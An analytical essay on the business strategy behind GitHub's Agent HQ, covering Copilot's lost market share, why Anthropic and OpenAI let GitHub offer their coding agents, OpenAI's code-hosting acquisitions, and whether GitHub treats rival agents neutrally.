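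One of Spolsky's examples is Microsoft itself. When IBM licensed an operating system from Microsoft for its personal computer, Microsoft kept the right to sell the same system to others. Hundreds of manufacturers then made compatible computers, and competition pushed their prices down. People bought more computers, nearly all of which needed Microsoft's software.

Coding agents could do the same for GitHub. Suppose it is worth $100 a month to a company to have an agent work on one developer's projects, and that the company must pay for both the agent and the place where the code lives. The most it would pay for the place is

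100 − price of the agent

If only one good agent exists, its maker might charge $70, which leaves at most $30 for GitHub. If three similar agents compete and the price falls to $25, up to $75 is left for GitHub. GitHub can also benefit without raising its prices, because customers use more agents when they are cheaper, which increases demand for the storage, testing and review that GitHub provides.

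GitHub can keep the extra money only if it is harder to replace than the agents are. If customers could easily move to another host, competition would push down hosts' prices too. The strategy therefore depends on the parts of GitHub that are hard to move, such as issues and review history.

This logic also conflicts somewhat with what GitHub tells developers. Rodriguez's example of a divided review assumes that agents have different strengths, but the complement strategy works best when they are interchangeable. GitHub would do well if agents were different enough for developers to want several, but similar enough that losing any one of them would do GitHub little harm.

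Nadella has explained more of this than GitHub's executives have. In the November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what advantage Microsoft had over newer coding tools. Nadella replied that the code those tools produce goes to GitHub anyway, and that its rivals "can succeed along with us". Later in the interview, he said that if software can choose among models for each task, "the commodity there will be models".

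On 28 January 2026, a week before the launch, Nadella told Microsoft's investors that Agent HQ was "the organizing layer for all coding agents" (Microsoft (2026)). On the same call, he described managing agents in general as "a major new category and significant growth opportunity".

Dylan Patel, an industry analyst who took part in the podcast interview, objected that although GitHub would grow whichever agent won, it might grow by only 10% to 20% a year, while sales of coding agents had grown about tenfold in one year. Hosting everyone's agents would be little compensation if most of the money went to the companies that made them. Nadella replied that a smaller share of a much larger market could still be a good business, as it had been for Microsoft in cloud computing.

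GitHub's position also differs from Microsoft's in the 1980s because GitHub makes a coding agent, Copilot, whereas Microsoft did not make personal computers. Cheap, interchangeable agents would help GitHub as a host but hurt its Copilot sales.

### Facts and bets

The whole argument rests on four premises:

1. Agents will multiply.
2. No single agent will win.
3. Coordinating agents will be difficult enough that customers pay for help.
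4. GitHub is the company best placed to provide that help.

Agents' work was already growing at the launch. In October 2025 Nadella told investors that coding agents were driving record use of GitHub, with more than 500 million pull requests merged in a year (Microsoft (2025)). Rodriguez later told Turing Post that the real jump came in December 2025, when models became good enough to take on large tasks without constant correction. GitHub had announced Agent HQ before that jump, so its timing was good in this respect. By June 2026 Latent Space was discussing 14-fold growth in commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history.

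GitHub was betting that individual teams would want agents from several suppliers. Few of the repositories in the 2025 sample had pull requests from agents from more than one supplier. A team happy with Claude Code gains little from being able to choose Codex as well.

No agent had won the market by the launch, and GitHub was also betting that none would soon. In November 2025, Patel cited estimates that put Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor at around $1 billion in revenue each, with Codex not far behind. Some experienced users have since planned for continued competition. The former Meta engineer in ByteByteGo's *An Ex-Meta L8's Agentic Engineering Setup*, for example, considers command-line harnesses "quite commoditized" and avoids features that would tie him to one supplier.

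That engineer may be unusually disciplined. Spolsky warned that even small differences stop software from being a true commodity, and admitted that he wouldn't switch browsers because he was used to one keyboard shortcut. An agent that has stored months of a team's preferences would be much harder to give up than a browser.

The premise about coordination was the most doubtful, because several kinds of coordination were already easy to get. In the week GitHub announced Agent HQ, Cursor released a version of its editor that could also run many agents in parallel, according to Runtime's *GitHub calls HQ; Coding upstarts drop new models*. TechTarget noted that most other large suppliers of business technology were offering control planes too. Agents can also coordinate each other. The recipe on slhck.info includes a step where the user asks Claude to set up a team with one agent for each part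 of a program and tells it to use Codex for those agents.

Authority over the code is scarcer, because a rule that a person must approve every agent's change only works where changes are merged, and GitHub's customers merge on GitHub. Nadella expects customers to need this kind of control for a long time. On the October call he argued that models would remain "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and unreliable at others, so they would need a system around them to compensate. Dwarkesh Patel put the opposite case to him, that if agents can work alone for days, the software around them may matter less and the companies that make the models could take most of the profit. Nadella conceded that "time will tell".

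GitHub was best placed to handle storage and review because it already had 180 million developers, their code and their rules for merging. Luis Bitencourt-Emilio, a GitHub executive, said of competing tools in a 2026 interview, *Luis Bitencourt-Emilio @ GitHub*, that "they're all running on GitHub anyway". But this also meant that developers could use an outside agent and still get GitHub's pull requests and merging rules. GitHub was betting that they would start and supervise agents there as well, even though, as VentureBeat pointed out, a specialised tool built around its own agent may give them a better experience.

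## The case that GitHub was defending Copilot

Some of GitHub's customers already preferred a specialised tool. One was Hireology, which had paused Copilot but thought Agent HQ might persuade it to return. Hireology's Scott Gainous told TechTarget that his team had seen benchmarks for both Claude Code and Anthropic's Sonnet models. Copilot customers had been able to choose Sonnet for about a year, so Hireology could have stayed with Copilot if it had wanted only the model. The team leaned towards Claude Code anyway, which suggests that Anthropic's agent was part of the attraction.

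A company that can run Claude through Copilot has less reason to cancel its subscription, even if nobody there uses GitHub's own agent. GitHub keeps the subscription but has to cover the cost of a rival's agent, which makes most sense if it expected many customers to leave otherwise. TechRadar's *GitHub integrates Claude and Codex AI coding agents directly into GitHub* similarly described the February launch as an attempt at "attracting and retaining users who want more flexibility".

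Gainous speaks for only one company, though. To judge how many others were tempted, we have to look at revenue and usage.

### How Copilot lost its lead

In May 2025 the newsletter Every called Copilot the biggest player in the market for coding agents. Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, compared Copilot's competition with two newer AI code editors, Cursor and Windsurf, to Windows against Mac and iPhone against Android. Apple doesn't sell Android phones, but five months later GitHub was promising to include competitors' agents in a Copilot subscription, so its approach to competing had changed.

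Claude Code had become publicly available that May. The best figures for what happened next are estimates by Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in Dwarkesh Patel's November interview with Nadella. They are for run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. At the start of 2025, Copilot was earning about $500 million a year and had no close competitor. By November its revenue had roughly doubled, but Claude Code and Cursor had each caught up with it, and Codex was at $700 million to $800 million. Coding agents as a whole were earning $5 billion to $6 billion.

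Copilot's share of the market follows from these figures:

Copilot's revenue ÷ all coding agents' revenue = $1 billion ÷ $5–6 billion ≈ 17–20%

Dylan Patel put the share more cautiously at under 25%, down from nearly 100% a year earlier.

By the same estimates, Copilot was earning only about $500 million a year, while its competitors were earning at least $4 billion by November. If every Copilot customer had left and spent the same amount elsewhere, they would have supplied no more than an eighth of the competitors' revenue. People who switch to an agent may spend more than they did on Copilot, but most of that revenue probably still came from customers who had never paid for Copilot or who bought a second tool and kept the first. GitHub's main problem was that so much of the new spending was going to other companies, rather than that existing customers were leaving.

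### The weeks around the launch

Competition intensified on 2 February 2026, two days before GitHub added Claude and Codex, when OpenAI released a Codex app for Macs. OpenAI said more than a million developers had used Codex in the past month, according to Fortune (2026), which suggested the company was trying to strengthen its position among developers. Codex usage had doubled since mid-December, when OpenAI released a new coding model, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

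Claude Code's revenue was growing even faster. Later in February, Anthropic put the product's run-rate revenue at more than $2.5 billion, over twice the level at the start of the year. Anthropic also said that weekly users had doubled since 1 January, but ITPro's *Anthropic says $30bn funding round will help ‘fuel’ frontier AI research* noted that the company had not disclosed how many there were.

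The table sets these figures beside those for Copilot and Cursor.

| Product | Date | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | October 2025 | Over 26 million | Users, whether or not they paid | Microsoft |
| Copilot | November 2025 | About $1 billion | Estimated run-rate revenue | Patel |
| Copilot | January 2026 | Over 4.7 million | Paying subscribers | Microsoft |
| Claude Code | November 2025 | About $1 billion | Estimated run-rate revenue | Patel |
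| Claude Code | February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | Run-rate revenue stated by Anthropic | ITPro |
| Cursor | November 2025 | About $1 billion | Estimated run-rate revenue | Patel |
| Codex | November 2025 | $700–800 million | Estimated run-rate revenue | Patel |
| Codex | February 2026 | Over 1 million | Developers who used it in the past month | Fortune |

Copilot's 26 million users can't be compared directly with Codex's one million, because the two figures measure different things. When Microsoft announced 20 million Copilot users in July 2025, Windows Report's *GitHub Copilot Hits 20 Million Users as AI Coding Market Heats Up* pointed out that this counted everyone who had ever used it. Microsoft also said in October that 80% of new developers on GitHub started with Copilot in their first week. Many of the 26 million may therefore have tried it once and moved on. Nadella confusingly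 called them "subs" on the podcast. The number of paying subscribers, a better guide, was less than a fifth as large.

*Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), published the day after the launch, calculated that Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits on GitHub and predicted more than 20% by the end of the year. It also said that Copilot had wasted a year's head start. But the 4% figure leaves out private repositories, where companies keep most of their code and Copilot's business customers would mostly be working. The analysis also comes from SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's firm, so it isn't independent of the market estimates above. The firm uses Claude Code heavily, which may have made its analysts more enthusiastic about it.

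GitHub could see for itself that rival agents were popular. In the 2025 sample, Codex had opened more than four times as many pull requests as Copilot's agent.

Surveys offer less evidence about who was switching. O'Laughlin and colleagues cite Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, in which 31% of respondents used coding agents. That figure covers agents in general, so it doesn't show how many people had left Copilot for Claude Code. It does suggest that most developers had not yet chosen an agent. GitHub risked losing many of them before they became customers, and those losses would not appear as cancellations.

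### What Microsoft's own engineers were using

Microsoft could compare Copilot with Claude Code first-hand. In January 2026 The Verge reported that several thousand Microsoft employees were using Anthropic's agent. According to heise's *Microsoft's unusual test*, which summarised the report, Microsoft had asked the division behind Windows, Outlook and Teams to install it. Software engineers were to use and compare both products. Microsoft also encouraged designers and project managers with no programming experience to try Claude Code, for example to build prototypes.

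Microsoft introduced Claude Code and Copilot's command-line tool to its engineers in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) later studied the rollout across tens of thousands of them.

CoreAI, the division that runs GitHub, was the first team at Microsoft to start testing Claude Code. LeadDev's *Why Microsoft engineers are using Claude Code* (2026) repeated The Verge's finding that CoreAI had been testing it for several months. The people responsible for Copilot therefore knew its competitor well by the February launch. They may have known it well by the October announcement too, but "several months" is too vague to establish that.

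Asking a whole division to install a competitor's product goes some way beyond market research. At the least, Microsoft thought its staff might get something from Claude Code that they weren't getting from Copilot. The innocent explanation is that any sensible company studies its competitors' products, and Microsoft said that Copilot remained its main coding tool. Jay Parikh, who runs CoreAI, had told Runtime in November that his engineers "obviously try out lots of other tools from other companies".

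There is less reporting on Microsoft executives' reasoning. ITPro's *Microsoft is shaking up GitHub in preparation for a battle* said in early 2026 that the company was moving teams around to strengthen GitHub's agent tools. ITPro took this from Business Insider, whose unnamed sources linked the changes to competition from Anthropic and Cursor. After the launch, The Information reported that Parikh had privately warned colleagues of a critical threat to GitHub. Both accounts fit the defensive explanation, but neither shows what executives were thinking when they approved Agent HQ.

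Parikh's public comments at least date from the time of the October announcement. That week he told the newsletter Sources, "We need to move faster," and said Microsoft needed "better tools, different tools". Sources concluded that products such as Cursor could leave Microsoft behind. If GitHub failed to connect with the new agents, developers might eventually move their code elsewhere too.

### What Nadella said about the threat

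The best evidence on motive comes from Nadella. In the November interview, Dylan Patel described Copilot's fall in market share and asked why anyone should be confident that Microsoft would keep winning. Nadella said Microsoft had "no birthright" to success and had to be competitive. He said this was why he was optimistic about Agent HQ, which would turn GitHub into "a place where all these agents come".

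When asked about Copilot's lost share, Microsoft's chief executive offered Agent HQ as part of the answer. A few minutes earlier, after describing the new system, he had said that Microsoft had to compete and innovate, and "If we don't, we will get toppled." He made these remarks about a week after Agent HQ was announced and three months before Claude and Codex arrived.

He also seemed fairly relaxed about the competition. Looking at a chart of revenue estimates, he said Copilot still led, and he took the many new companies as a sign that Microsoft was in the right market. An executive talking to a podcaster has good reasons to sound calm, but his comparison with Microsoft's cloud business also fits someone who expected to do well without winning back Copilot's old share.

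Microsoft put a high value on Copilot customers. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors in January that demand for computing capacity exceeded supply. She said Microsoft first met the growing needs of its own products, including GitHub Copilot, then those of its researchers, and gave its cloud customers what was left. Azure, its cloud business, would have grown by more than 40% rather than 39%, she said, if it had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft's share price had fallen after the results, partly because some investors had hoped for faster growth. On the same call, Nadella defended the policy by saying that winning a GitHub Copilot customer mattered, as winning an Azure customer did. Since Microsoft was willing to give up some cloud growth to supply Copilot, it had an obvious interest in stopping Copilot's customers from cancelling.

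### Copilot was still growing

The obvious objection is that Copilot was growing. It had 4.7 million paying subscribers in January 2026, up 75% from about 2.7 million a year earlier. *GitHub Copilot surges as Agent HQ targets AI ecosystem* (Bacudo, 2026) reported that Kyle Daigle credited the growth to both individual developers and large organisations. Siemens, for instance, was adopting the full GitHub platform after giving Copilot to 30,000 developers.

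This rules out a mass departure but not a steady loss of customers, because Microsoft reports only the total. The total would rise by two million if two million people subscribed during the year and nobody cancelled, or if 2.5 million subscribed and half a million cancelled. Microsoft could settle this by publishing its cancellation rate, ideally with separate figures for individuals and companies, but it hasn't.

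Some of the growth may have come from offering rival agents. Subscriptions to Copilot Pro+, the plan that had included Codex in the test edition of VS Code since late October, rose 77% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Microsoft didn't say how many Pro+ subscribers there were or why they had joined, and Codex in a test edition probably accounts for only a small part of the increase. But because Codex was already available, the January figures don't show how Copilot would have done without any rival agents.

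Large companies seem to have been in little hurry to switch to a better agent. Forrester's analysts found that customers at the October conference wanted guidance on using agents as much as they wanted new tools. The risk of losing customers was probably greatest among individual developers and smaller technology companies, which can change tools in an afternoon. If so, a purely defensive launch would have started with the cheaper plans. GitHub started with Pro+ and Enterprise, the most expensive ones, which looks more like an attempt to persuade customers to upgrade. But it added the cheaper plans three weeks later, so the order may only reflect a cautious rollout.

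### Earlier openness and the timing of the decision

GitHub had also been offering competitors' models since late 2024, when, according to Dylan Patel, Copilot had the market almost to itself. That counts against the idea that GitHub opens its products to rivals only under pressure. It was already selling Claude models voluntarily, and might well have gone on to sell the Claude agent without such pressure.

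However, GitHub gives up more by adding a rival's agent than by adding a rival's model, because the customer no longer uses GitHub's own harness. Competition plausibly explains why GitHub took this further step in 2025 and not in 2024. Hireology's case supports this, since access to Anthropic's models hadn't been enough to keep its team on Copilot.

GitHub named all five Agent HQ partners on 28 October 2025, and must have been negotiating with them before that. The surge in Claude Code's revenue in early 2026 and the doubling in Codex usage came later, so they can't have prompted the original decision to include rival agents. Copilot's loss of market share during 2025 could have prompted it, because most of that loss had happened by the autumn.

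Claude and Codex were both growing quickly by the time GitHub delivered them, which might explain why it delivered them first and extended them to cheaper plans within weeks. But those two agents may have been ready before the others. Codex was already running in a version of VS Code in October, and GitHub has never explained the order of release.

Cursor's absence is harder to explain if GitHub was defending Copilot. Cursor was one of Copilot's three largest competitors, yet GitHub didn't name it among the five partners, which did include xAI, a much smaller presence in coding. Cursor sells its own code editor, so it competes with VS Code as well as Copilot, and either GitHub or Cursor might have had reasons to refuse. Agent HQ could offer little to a customer who preferred Cursor's editor, so it was a much better defence against Claude Code and Codex than against Cursor.

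### Whose loss it would have been

This evidence shows that Microsoft's leaders knew about the competition and publicly connected Agent HQ with it, but not that they would have kept rival agents out if Copilot's market position had been secure. To show that, we would need something like a planning document from before October 2025 that compared expected cancellations with and without Agent HQ, and no such document is public.

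GitHub and Microsoft also had different amounts to lose. If a customer cancelled Copilot and paid OpenAI for Codex, GitHub lost a subscription, but Microsoft still received a share of OpenAI's revenue. On the October 2025 earnings call, Nadella said that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. According to heise, Anthropic committed in November to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. Microsoft could therefore earn money from both companies' growth even when they took customers from Copilot. It had no comparable income from customers who left for Cursor, the major competitor that GitHub had not signed up.

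## What Anthropic and OpenAI said, and what they gained

Anthropic and OpenAI were already winning customers without GitHub's help, so it isn't obvious why either let GitHub sell its agent. Each company gave brief public explanations in two statements that GitHub used to publicise Agent HQ, one in October 2025 and one in February 2026.

### What they said

Watson (2025), in *GitHub unveils Agent HQ for integrated AI coding workflow*, quoted both October statements. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said Claude would pick up issues, create branches and respond to pull requests "like any other collaborator". He said developers and agents would build together on GitHub, which he called "the infrastructure you already trust".

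Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic's head of platform, said in GitHub's February launch post that the company was bringing Claude into GitHub "to meet developers where they are" and wanted to give them reasoning power "right where they need it".

Alexander Embiricos, OpenAI's product lead for Codex, spoke for the company in both October and February. His February statement repeated most of the October one, including the line that OpenAI shared "GitHub's vision of meeting developers wherever they work" and a reminder that the first Codex model had helped power Copilot. In October he looked forward to reaching millions more developers, and in February he said they could use Codex "directly in their primary workspace". Because so much of the text was reused, we can learn little from the February statement about what OpenAI thought by then.

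"Primary workspace" was still an odd phrase, because OpenAI had released its own Codex app for Macs two days earlier and presumably hoped that some developers would spend most of their day there instead.

Krieger, Lesse and Embiricos did not mention that their agents compete with Copilot. That omission is normal in a partner's publicity, but it makes the two companies' actions better evidence of their motives than their statements.

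### What the labs gained

Commercially, meeting developers where they are means selling through a supplier they already use. Suppose five programmers at a bank want to try Claude. If the bank buys it from Anthropic, its lawyers must agree a new contract, its security team must review a new supplier, and its finance department gets another bill. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the company research firm Sacra, Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 per seat per month, with a minimum of 20 seats and usage charged on top. The bank would therefore pay at least $400 a month for its five programmers, before usage charges.

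If the bank already has Copilot, an administrator can turn Claude on in the settings, and the security team has much less to review.

Just over a million developers were using Codex monthly in February, so Copilot's 4.7 million paying subscribers were a large audience for OpenAI.

Codex then grew so fast that OpenAI soon needed this audience less. Fortune (2026) reported that Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users by early March, after a new model more than tripled the number. Quartz reported 3 million in April and more than 5 million in June. Weekly users aren't the same as paying subscribers, so we can't say Codex had overtaken Copilot. OpenAI also hasn't said how many of these users came through GitHub. But companies such as Cisco and Nvidia had already rolled Codex out to their developers by March, so OpenAI had other ways into large businesses.

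Being available on GitHub probably helped OpenAI more than Anthropic. Sacra says that companies often use both labs and move work between them as new models come out. GitHub makes this easier, since a developer who usually picks Claude can pick Codex for the next task without opening another account. Easy switching helps the agent that is behind, which in February was Codex.

Anthropic also had a defensive reason to take part. If it had refused, GitHub would have offered its customers Codex as the only alternative to Copilot.

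### What they gave up

A developer who uses Claude through Copilot is GitHub's customer. GitHub sets the price, sends the bill and designs the screen where the developer chooses an agent.

By joining Agent HQ, Anthropic could help GitHub, a competitor, win back customers that Anthropic might otherwise have had to itself. Hireology's head of engineering, for example, thought Agent HQ might bring his team back to Copilot.

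Whether this is a good trade depends on how many of GitHub's customers would have bought the agent directly. Suppose a lab earns *d* from a direct customer and *g* from one who comes through GitHub, and that a share *s* of the GitHub customers would otherwise have bought direct. The lab's average gain from each GitHub customer is

g − (s × d)

If a direct customer is worth $100 to a lab and a GitHub customer is worth $40, the lab gains as long as fewer than 40% of its GitHub customers would otherwise have bought directly from it. These numbers are only an illustration, because GitHub and the labs haven't published their terms.

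The share is probably close to zero at companies that allow their staff to use only Copilot, and much higher among individuals, who can buy whatever they like. If so, the labs had more to gain from Copilot Enterprise and Copilot Business than from the individual plans.

The labs also lose the chance to sell these customers other products. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers together spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic would still get some of that growth through GitHub if GitHub pays for what its customers use. But a company that buys Claude Code directly from Anthropic may later buy Claude for its lawyers or finance team, and Anthropic is less likely to make that sale if it doesn't know who the customer is.

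GitHub can see which agent a developer tries first, whether the team merges the result, and which agent the developer picks next. An agent's maker would find this useful, especially for private projects, whose pull requests outsiders can't see. The companies don't appear to have published how much of this information GitHub shares with the agents' makers.

Anthropic and OpenAI take different views of who the seller is when customers buy their models through a cloud company, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If a customer spends $1 on Claude through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and the partner's cut as a sales cost. When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider and counts only its own share, about 20 cents of each dollar. Copilot is a different kind of sale,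 but OpenAI at least was used to Microsoft managing the customer relationship.

### How much Anthropic depends on GitHub

GitHub may have been one of Anthropic's largest customers before Agent HQ existed, because it had offered Claude models in Copilot since 2024. Reuters reported on Anthropic's prospectus in the autumn of 2026, and 程浅 (2026) summarised the findings in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* for the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Two customers, which the prospectus didn't name, each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The Information had reported earlier that some investors believed Anthropic's two biggest customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

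The guess is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with estimates of Copilot's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, so 12% is about $550 million. Dylan Patel's estimates suggest that Copilot took in roughly $750 million that year. GitHub would have been paying nearly three-quarters of that to Anthropic, on top of what it paid for other companies' models. GitHub may have been losing a great deal of money on Copilot, the customer may have been Microsoft as a whole, or the investors may have been wrong.

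Anthropic soon depended less on any single customer. According to Sacra, which draws on the filing, no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest supplied about 25% over that period and 21% in the third quarter. But Anthropic's revenue for the nine months was $33.2 billion, so a customer could have spent $3 billion and still been below 10%.

Large customers can also leave quickly. 程浅 notes that, apart from the two biggest, many had no long-term contract with Anthropic and could cut their spending at any time. Copilot and Cursor both offer models from several companies, so they could easily send more work to another supplier if Claude became too expensive or fell behind.

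Anthropic has given some customers a reason to move their spending to rivals by competing with them. In November, Forbes reported that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, had moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Sacra uses the case to illustrate the tension between selling models and selling finished products. GitHub has also been both a customer and a competitor of Anthropic since Claude Code came out. It responded by offering Anthropic's agent on its own platform, perhaps because so many Copilot customers wanted Claude that GitHub couldn't drop it.

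Microsoft is a supplier to Anthropic as well as a customer and a competitor. It sells Claude through Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it also has a long-term agreement to provide Anthropic with computing power. A serious quarrel over coding agents would therefore put these arrangements at risk as well as Agent HQ. Anthropic has been more careful about giving its partners control of the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold shares that normally carry no vote.

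### The same agents in other places

Neither lab gave GitHub anything exclusive. Around the time of the launch, Apple added direct support for Claude and Codex to Xcode, its program for writing iPhone and Mac apps, according to the developer-tools company Tessl. Both labs accepted Apple's offer, which was much the same as GitHub's.

OpenAI made another such deal in May, with the computer maker Dell. OpenAI (2026) said the two companies would help businesses run Codex in the environments where their most important data and systems "already live". The pitch is nearly the same as Embiricos's, with the customer's own data centre in place of GitHub.

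Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also has a $200 million partnership with the data company Snowflake, and has committed an initial $100 million to train and support firms that help customers adopt Claude. Sacra points out that cloud companies and app developers can sell competing products alongside Claude. GitHub does this, as do several of Anthropic's other partners, so the arrangement wasn't unusual for Anthropic.

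Both labs also kept selling their agents directly and were taking on more of the work that GitHub does for agents. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, now in beta, provides both the machine an agent runs on and the agent's working loop. It costs eight cents per hour while a session is active, plus the usual charge for the model. Anthropic designed it for longer tasks, whereas GitHub stops a session after 59 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a company's repositories for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, which overlaps with the security scanning that GitHub sells.

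OpenAI bought companies instead. In March OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Astral, which makes popular free tools for Python programmers. In June it agreed to buy Ona, whose cloud environments stay available as long as an agent needs them. OpenAI said people should be able to hand over ambitious work "without remaining tied to the machine where it began". Two months later Microsoft announced the Agent Host to solve a similar problem in VS Code, so the two partners were spending money separately on much the same work.

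OpenAI also wants Codex to be much more than one of several options for programmers. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs the product, told Fortune shortly before its March article that Codex was "becoming the standard agent", including for work that doesn't involve code. GitHub can help OpenAI reach programmers, but it isn't much help in selling an agent to other professionals, such as accountants.

### OpenAI's plans for hosting code

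None of these products replaced GitHub's basic service, storing code. In March 2026, about a month after Codex arrived on GitHub, The Information reported that OpenAI was also building a replacement for that service.

According to *OpenAI building GitHub alternative after frequent platform outages and disruptions*, Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, GitHub's outages had sometimes left OpenAI's engineers unable to save or share code for several hours. The project was at an early stage and probably months from completion. OpenAI might eventually sell it, which would mean competing with Microsoft, one of its biggest investors. TechSpot noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub made no comment and that Reuters had not verified the story.

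Eight months later, on 2 November, OpenAI (2026) confirmed part of it when it described Pando, a system it had built to store its own code. Engineers and agents can use Pando with ordinary Git tools. 听雨 (2026) reported in the QbitAI article *GitHub不堪重负！OpenAI收购替代品，A社原地自研，马斯克也要搞* that Pando began handling real work in April. With Codex, one engineer can prepare several changes at once, and each change sets off several automated jobs that also need a copy of the code. The old system slowed down under the load, and some merges failed. OpenAI says Pando cut the typical time for uploading a change by nearly 80%.

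Pando is for OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI made its plan for customers public two days later, on 4 November, when it announced that it would buy Pierre Computer Company. Pierre runs Code Storage, a paid service where apps and agents can store code and its history. It also makes two free tools, Trees and Diffs, which Codex already uses to show a project's files and the changes to them.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) quotes OpenAI as hoping to work with Pierre's team to "set the standard for modern software development", from an agent's first branch to the finished product. OpenAI plans to build Code Storage's features into Codex. The purchase still needed regulatory approval when OpenAI announced it, and the two companies will stay separate until it closes.

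Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer*, reported that observers saw the deal as a move against GitHub. Code Storage can handle a lot of code. One customer, the app-building service Lovable, was creating more than eight million repositories a week on it in August, according to 听雨. But most of those repositories belong to people who typed a few sentences and got a website. They have little need for code review or rules about who may merge a change, the features that keep professional teams on GitHub. OpenAI would have to add a good deal to Code Storage before a bank could move its developers there.

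听雨 reports that Anthropic has also moved its engineers' main code repository to its own system. The article doesn't mention any plan to sell that system.

### Partners or future competitors

The table compares what GitHub provides for a partner's agent with what each lab now has or is buying.

| What GitHub provides | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A place to start and follow tasks | Codex app | Claude Code, in the terminal, code editors and the cloud |
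| A machine for the agent | Ona's cloud environments (purchase agreed in June 2026) | Claude Managed Agents (beta) |
| Code storage for customers | Pierre's Code Storage (purchase agreed in November 2026) | No product reported |
| Code storage for the lab's own staff | Pando | An in-house system, according to 听雨 |

The labs may have used GitHub to reach its customers while they built a substitute. That explanation now fits the facts fairly well for OpenAI. If OpenAI completes both purchases and combines the products as planned, a developer could ask Codex for a change, check the result and store it without opening GitHub.

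OpenAI may not have been planning a hosting product when it joined Agent HQ. It had agreed to take part by October 2025, and The Information described the hosting project as still at an early stage in March 2026. OpenAI reportedly started the project because GitHub kept breaking down, which would have annoyed its engineers whatever the company thought of the partnership. It more likely set out to solve that problem and only later saw that the result could become a product.

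Anthropic seems more likely than OpenAI to remain a partner. It routinely sells through competitors, relies on Microsoft for some of its computing power, and has shown no sign of wanting to host its customers' code. Its agent products compete with GitHub's, but they already did before the launch.

Both labs also have good reason to stay on GitHub for now, even if they hope to need it less. The integration takes little work to maintain, and a lab that left would lose its share of Copilot's customers to the other. A better test of their intentions would be whether GitHub's versions of Claude and Codex get new features as soon as the labs' own apps do. If the GitHub versions started to fall months behind, that would suggest the labs were using them mainly to attract customers to their own products.

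## Whether GitHub is neutral ground

If the GitHub versions of Claude and Codex fall behind, GitHub may be responsible rather than the labs. GitHub decides where outside agents can run, which models they can use and how easy they are to find, and it sells an agent that competes with them. To be neutral ground, it would have to give rival agents the same access, price and prominence as its own.

### The sceptics' case

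When a customer assigns a bug to Claude instead of Copilot's agent, Anthropic presumably gets part of the money. Microsoft, whose CoreAI division runs GitHub, also trains its own coding models. If the customer used Copilot with one of those models, the work and the money would both stay within Microsoft.

GitHub could favor Copilot without banning rival agents. It could give Copilot new features first, make it the default and let GitHub's own software choose the model. GitHub could defend each decision as an improvement to the product, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise, because only GitHub can see how often customers choose each agent and how well the agents do on private projects.

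Microsoft's history adds to the suspicion. In 2001 an American appeals court upheld a ruling that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by favouring its own web browser over Netscape's. Microsoft has no such monopoly in coding agents, so the comparison is loose.

A host with an incentive to cheat may still behave well, so GitHub's record since February 2026 is a better guide to its neutrality than its incentives are. That record covers which agents GitHub has admitted, what outside agents can do, what customers get by default, how GitHub treats Microsoft's own products, and what it does with the data.

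### Which agents got in

The Verge's *GitHub is launching a hub for multiple AI coding agents* reported in October 2025 that agents from five companies would be available on GitHub "in the coming months". More than thirteen months later, agents from two of those companies were available.

| Promised agent | Position in early December 2026 | Other ways to use the company's products with GitHub |
|---|---|---|
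| Claude (Anthropic) | Available since February | Claude models in Copilot |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Available since February | GPT models in Copilot |
| Jules (Google) | Closed by Google | Gemini models in Copilot, Gemini CLI in Agentic Workflows |
| Devin (Cognition) | No sign of a release | Devin can open pull requests from outside |
| An xAI agent | No sign of a release | Grok models in Copilot |

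In June 2026 GitHub still described third-party agents as a preview, and Claude and Codex were the only two. VS Code's menu in December offered the same pair beside Copilot. Jules will not join them. Hale (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*, that Google had shut it down after less than two years. Google has another coding agent, Antigravity, but GitHub doesn't appear to have promised it. The October list named xAI but none of its products.

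This is a poor record for a promise that TechRadar was still repeating in February, but it is weak evidence of favouritism. If GitHub had wanted to protect Copilot by excluding competitors, it would have excluded Claude and Codex, which were far bigger threats than Devin. An integration also needs both companies to agree, and Cognition may have preferred to keep its customers in Windsurf, its own code editor, which competes with VS Code.

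The more serious criticism is that GitHub hasn't explained why any agent is missing, and doesn't seem to have published the conditions an agent must meet to appear in the menu beside Claude. A company that makes a good coding agent therefore can't look up how to qualify. GitHub may have sensible standards, but as long as they are private, admission looks like a series of business deals.

GitHub has been much more open to other companies' models than to their agents. When it retired several old models in October, GitHub (2026) pointed customers to newer ones from Google, OpenAI and xAI, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Google and xAI therefore reach Copilot customers, but only through GitHub's harness.

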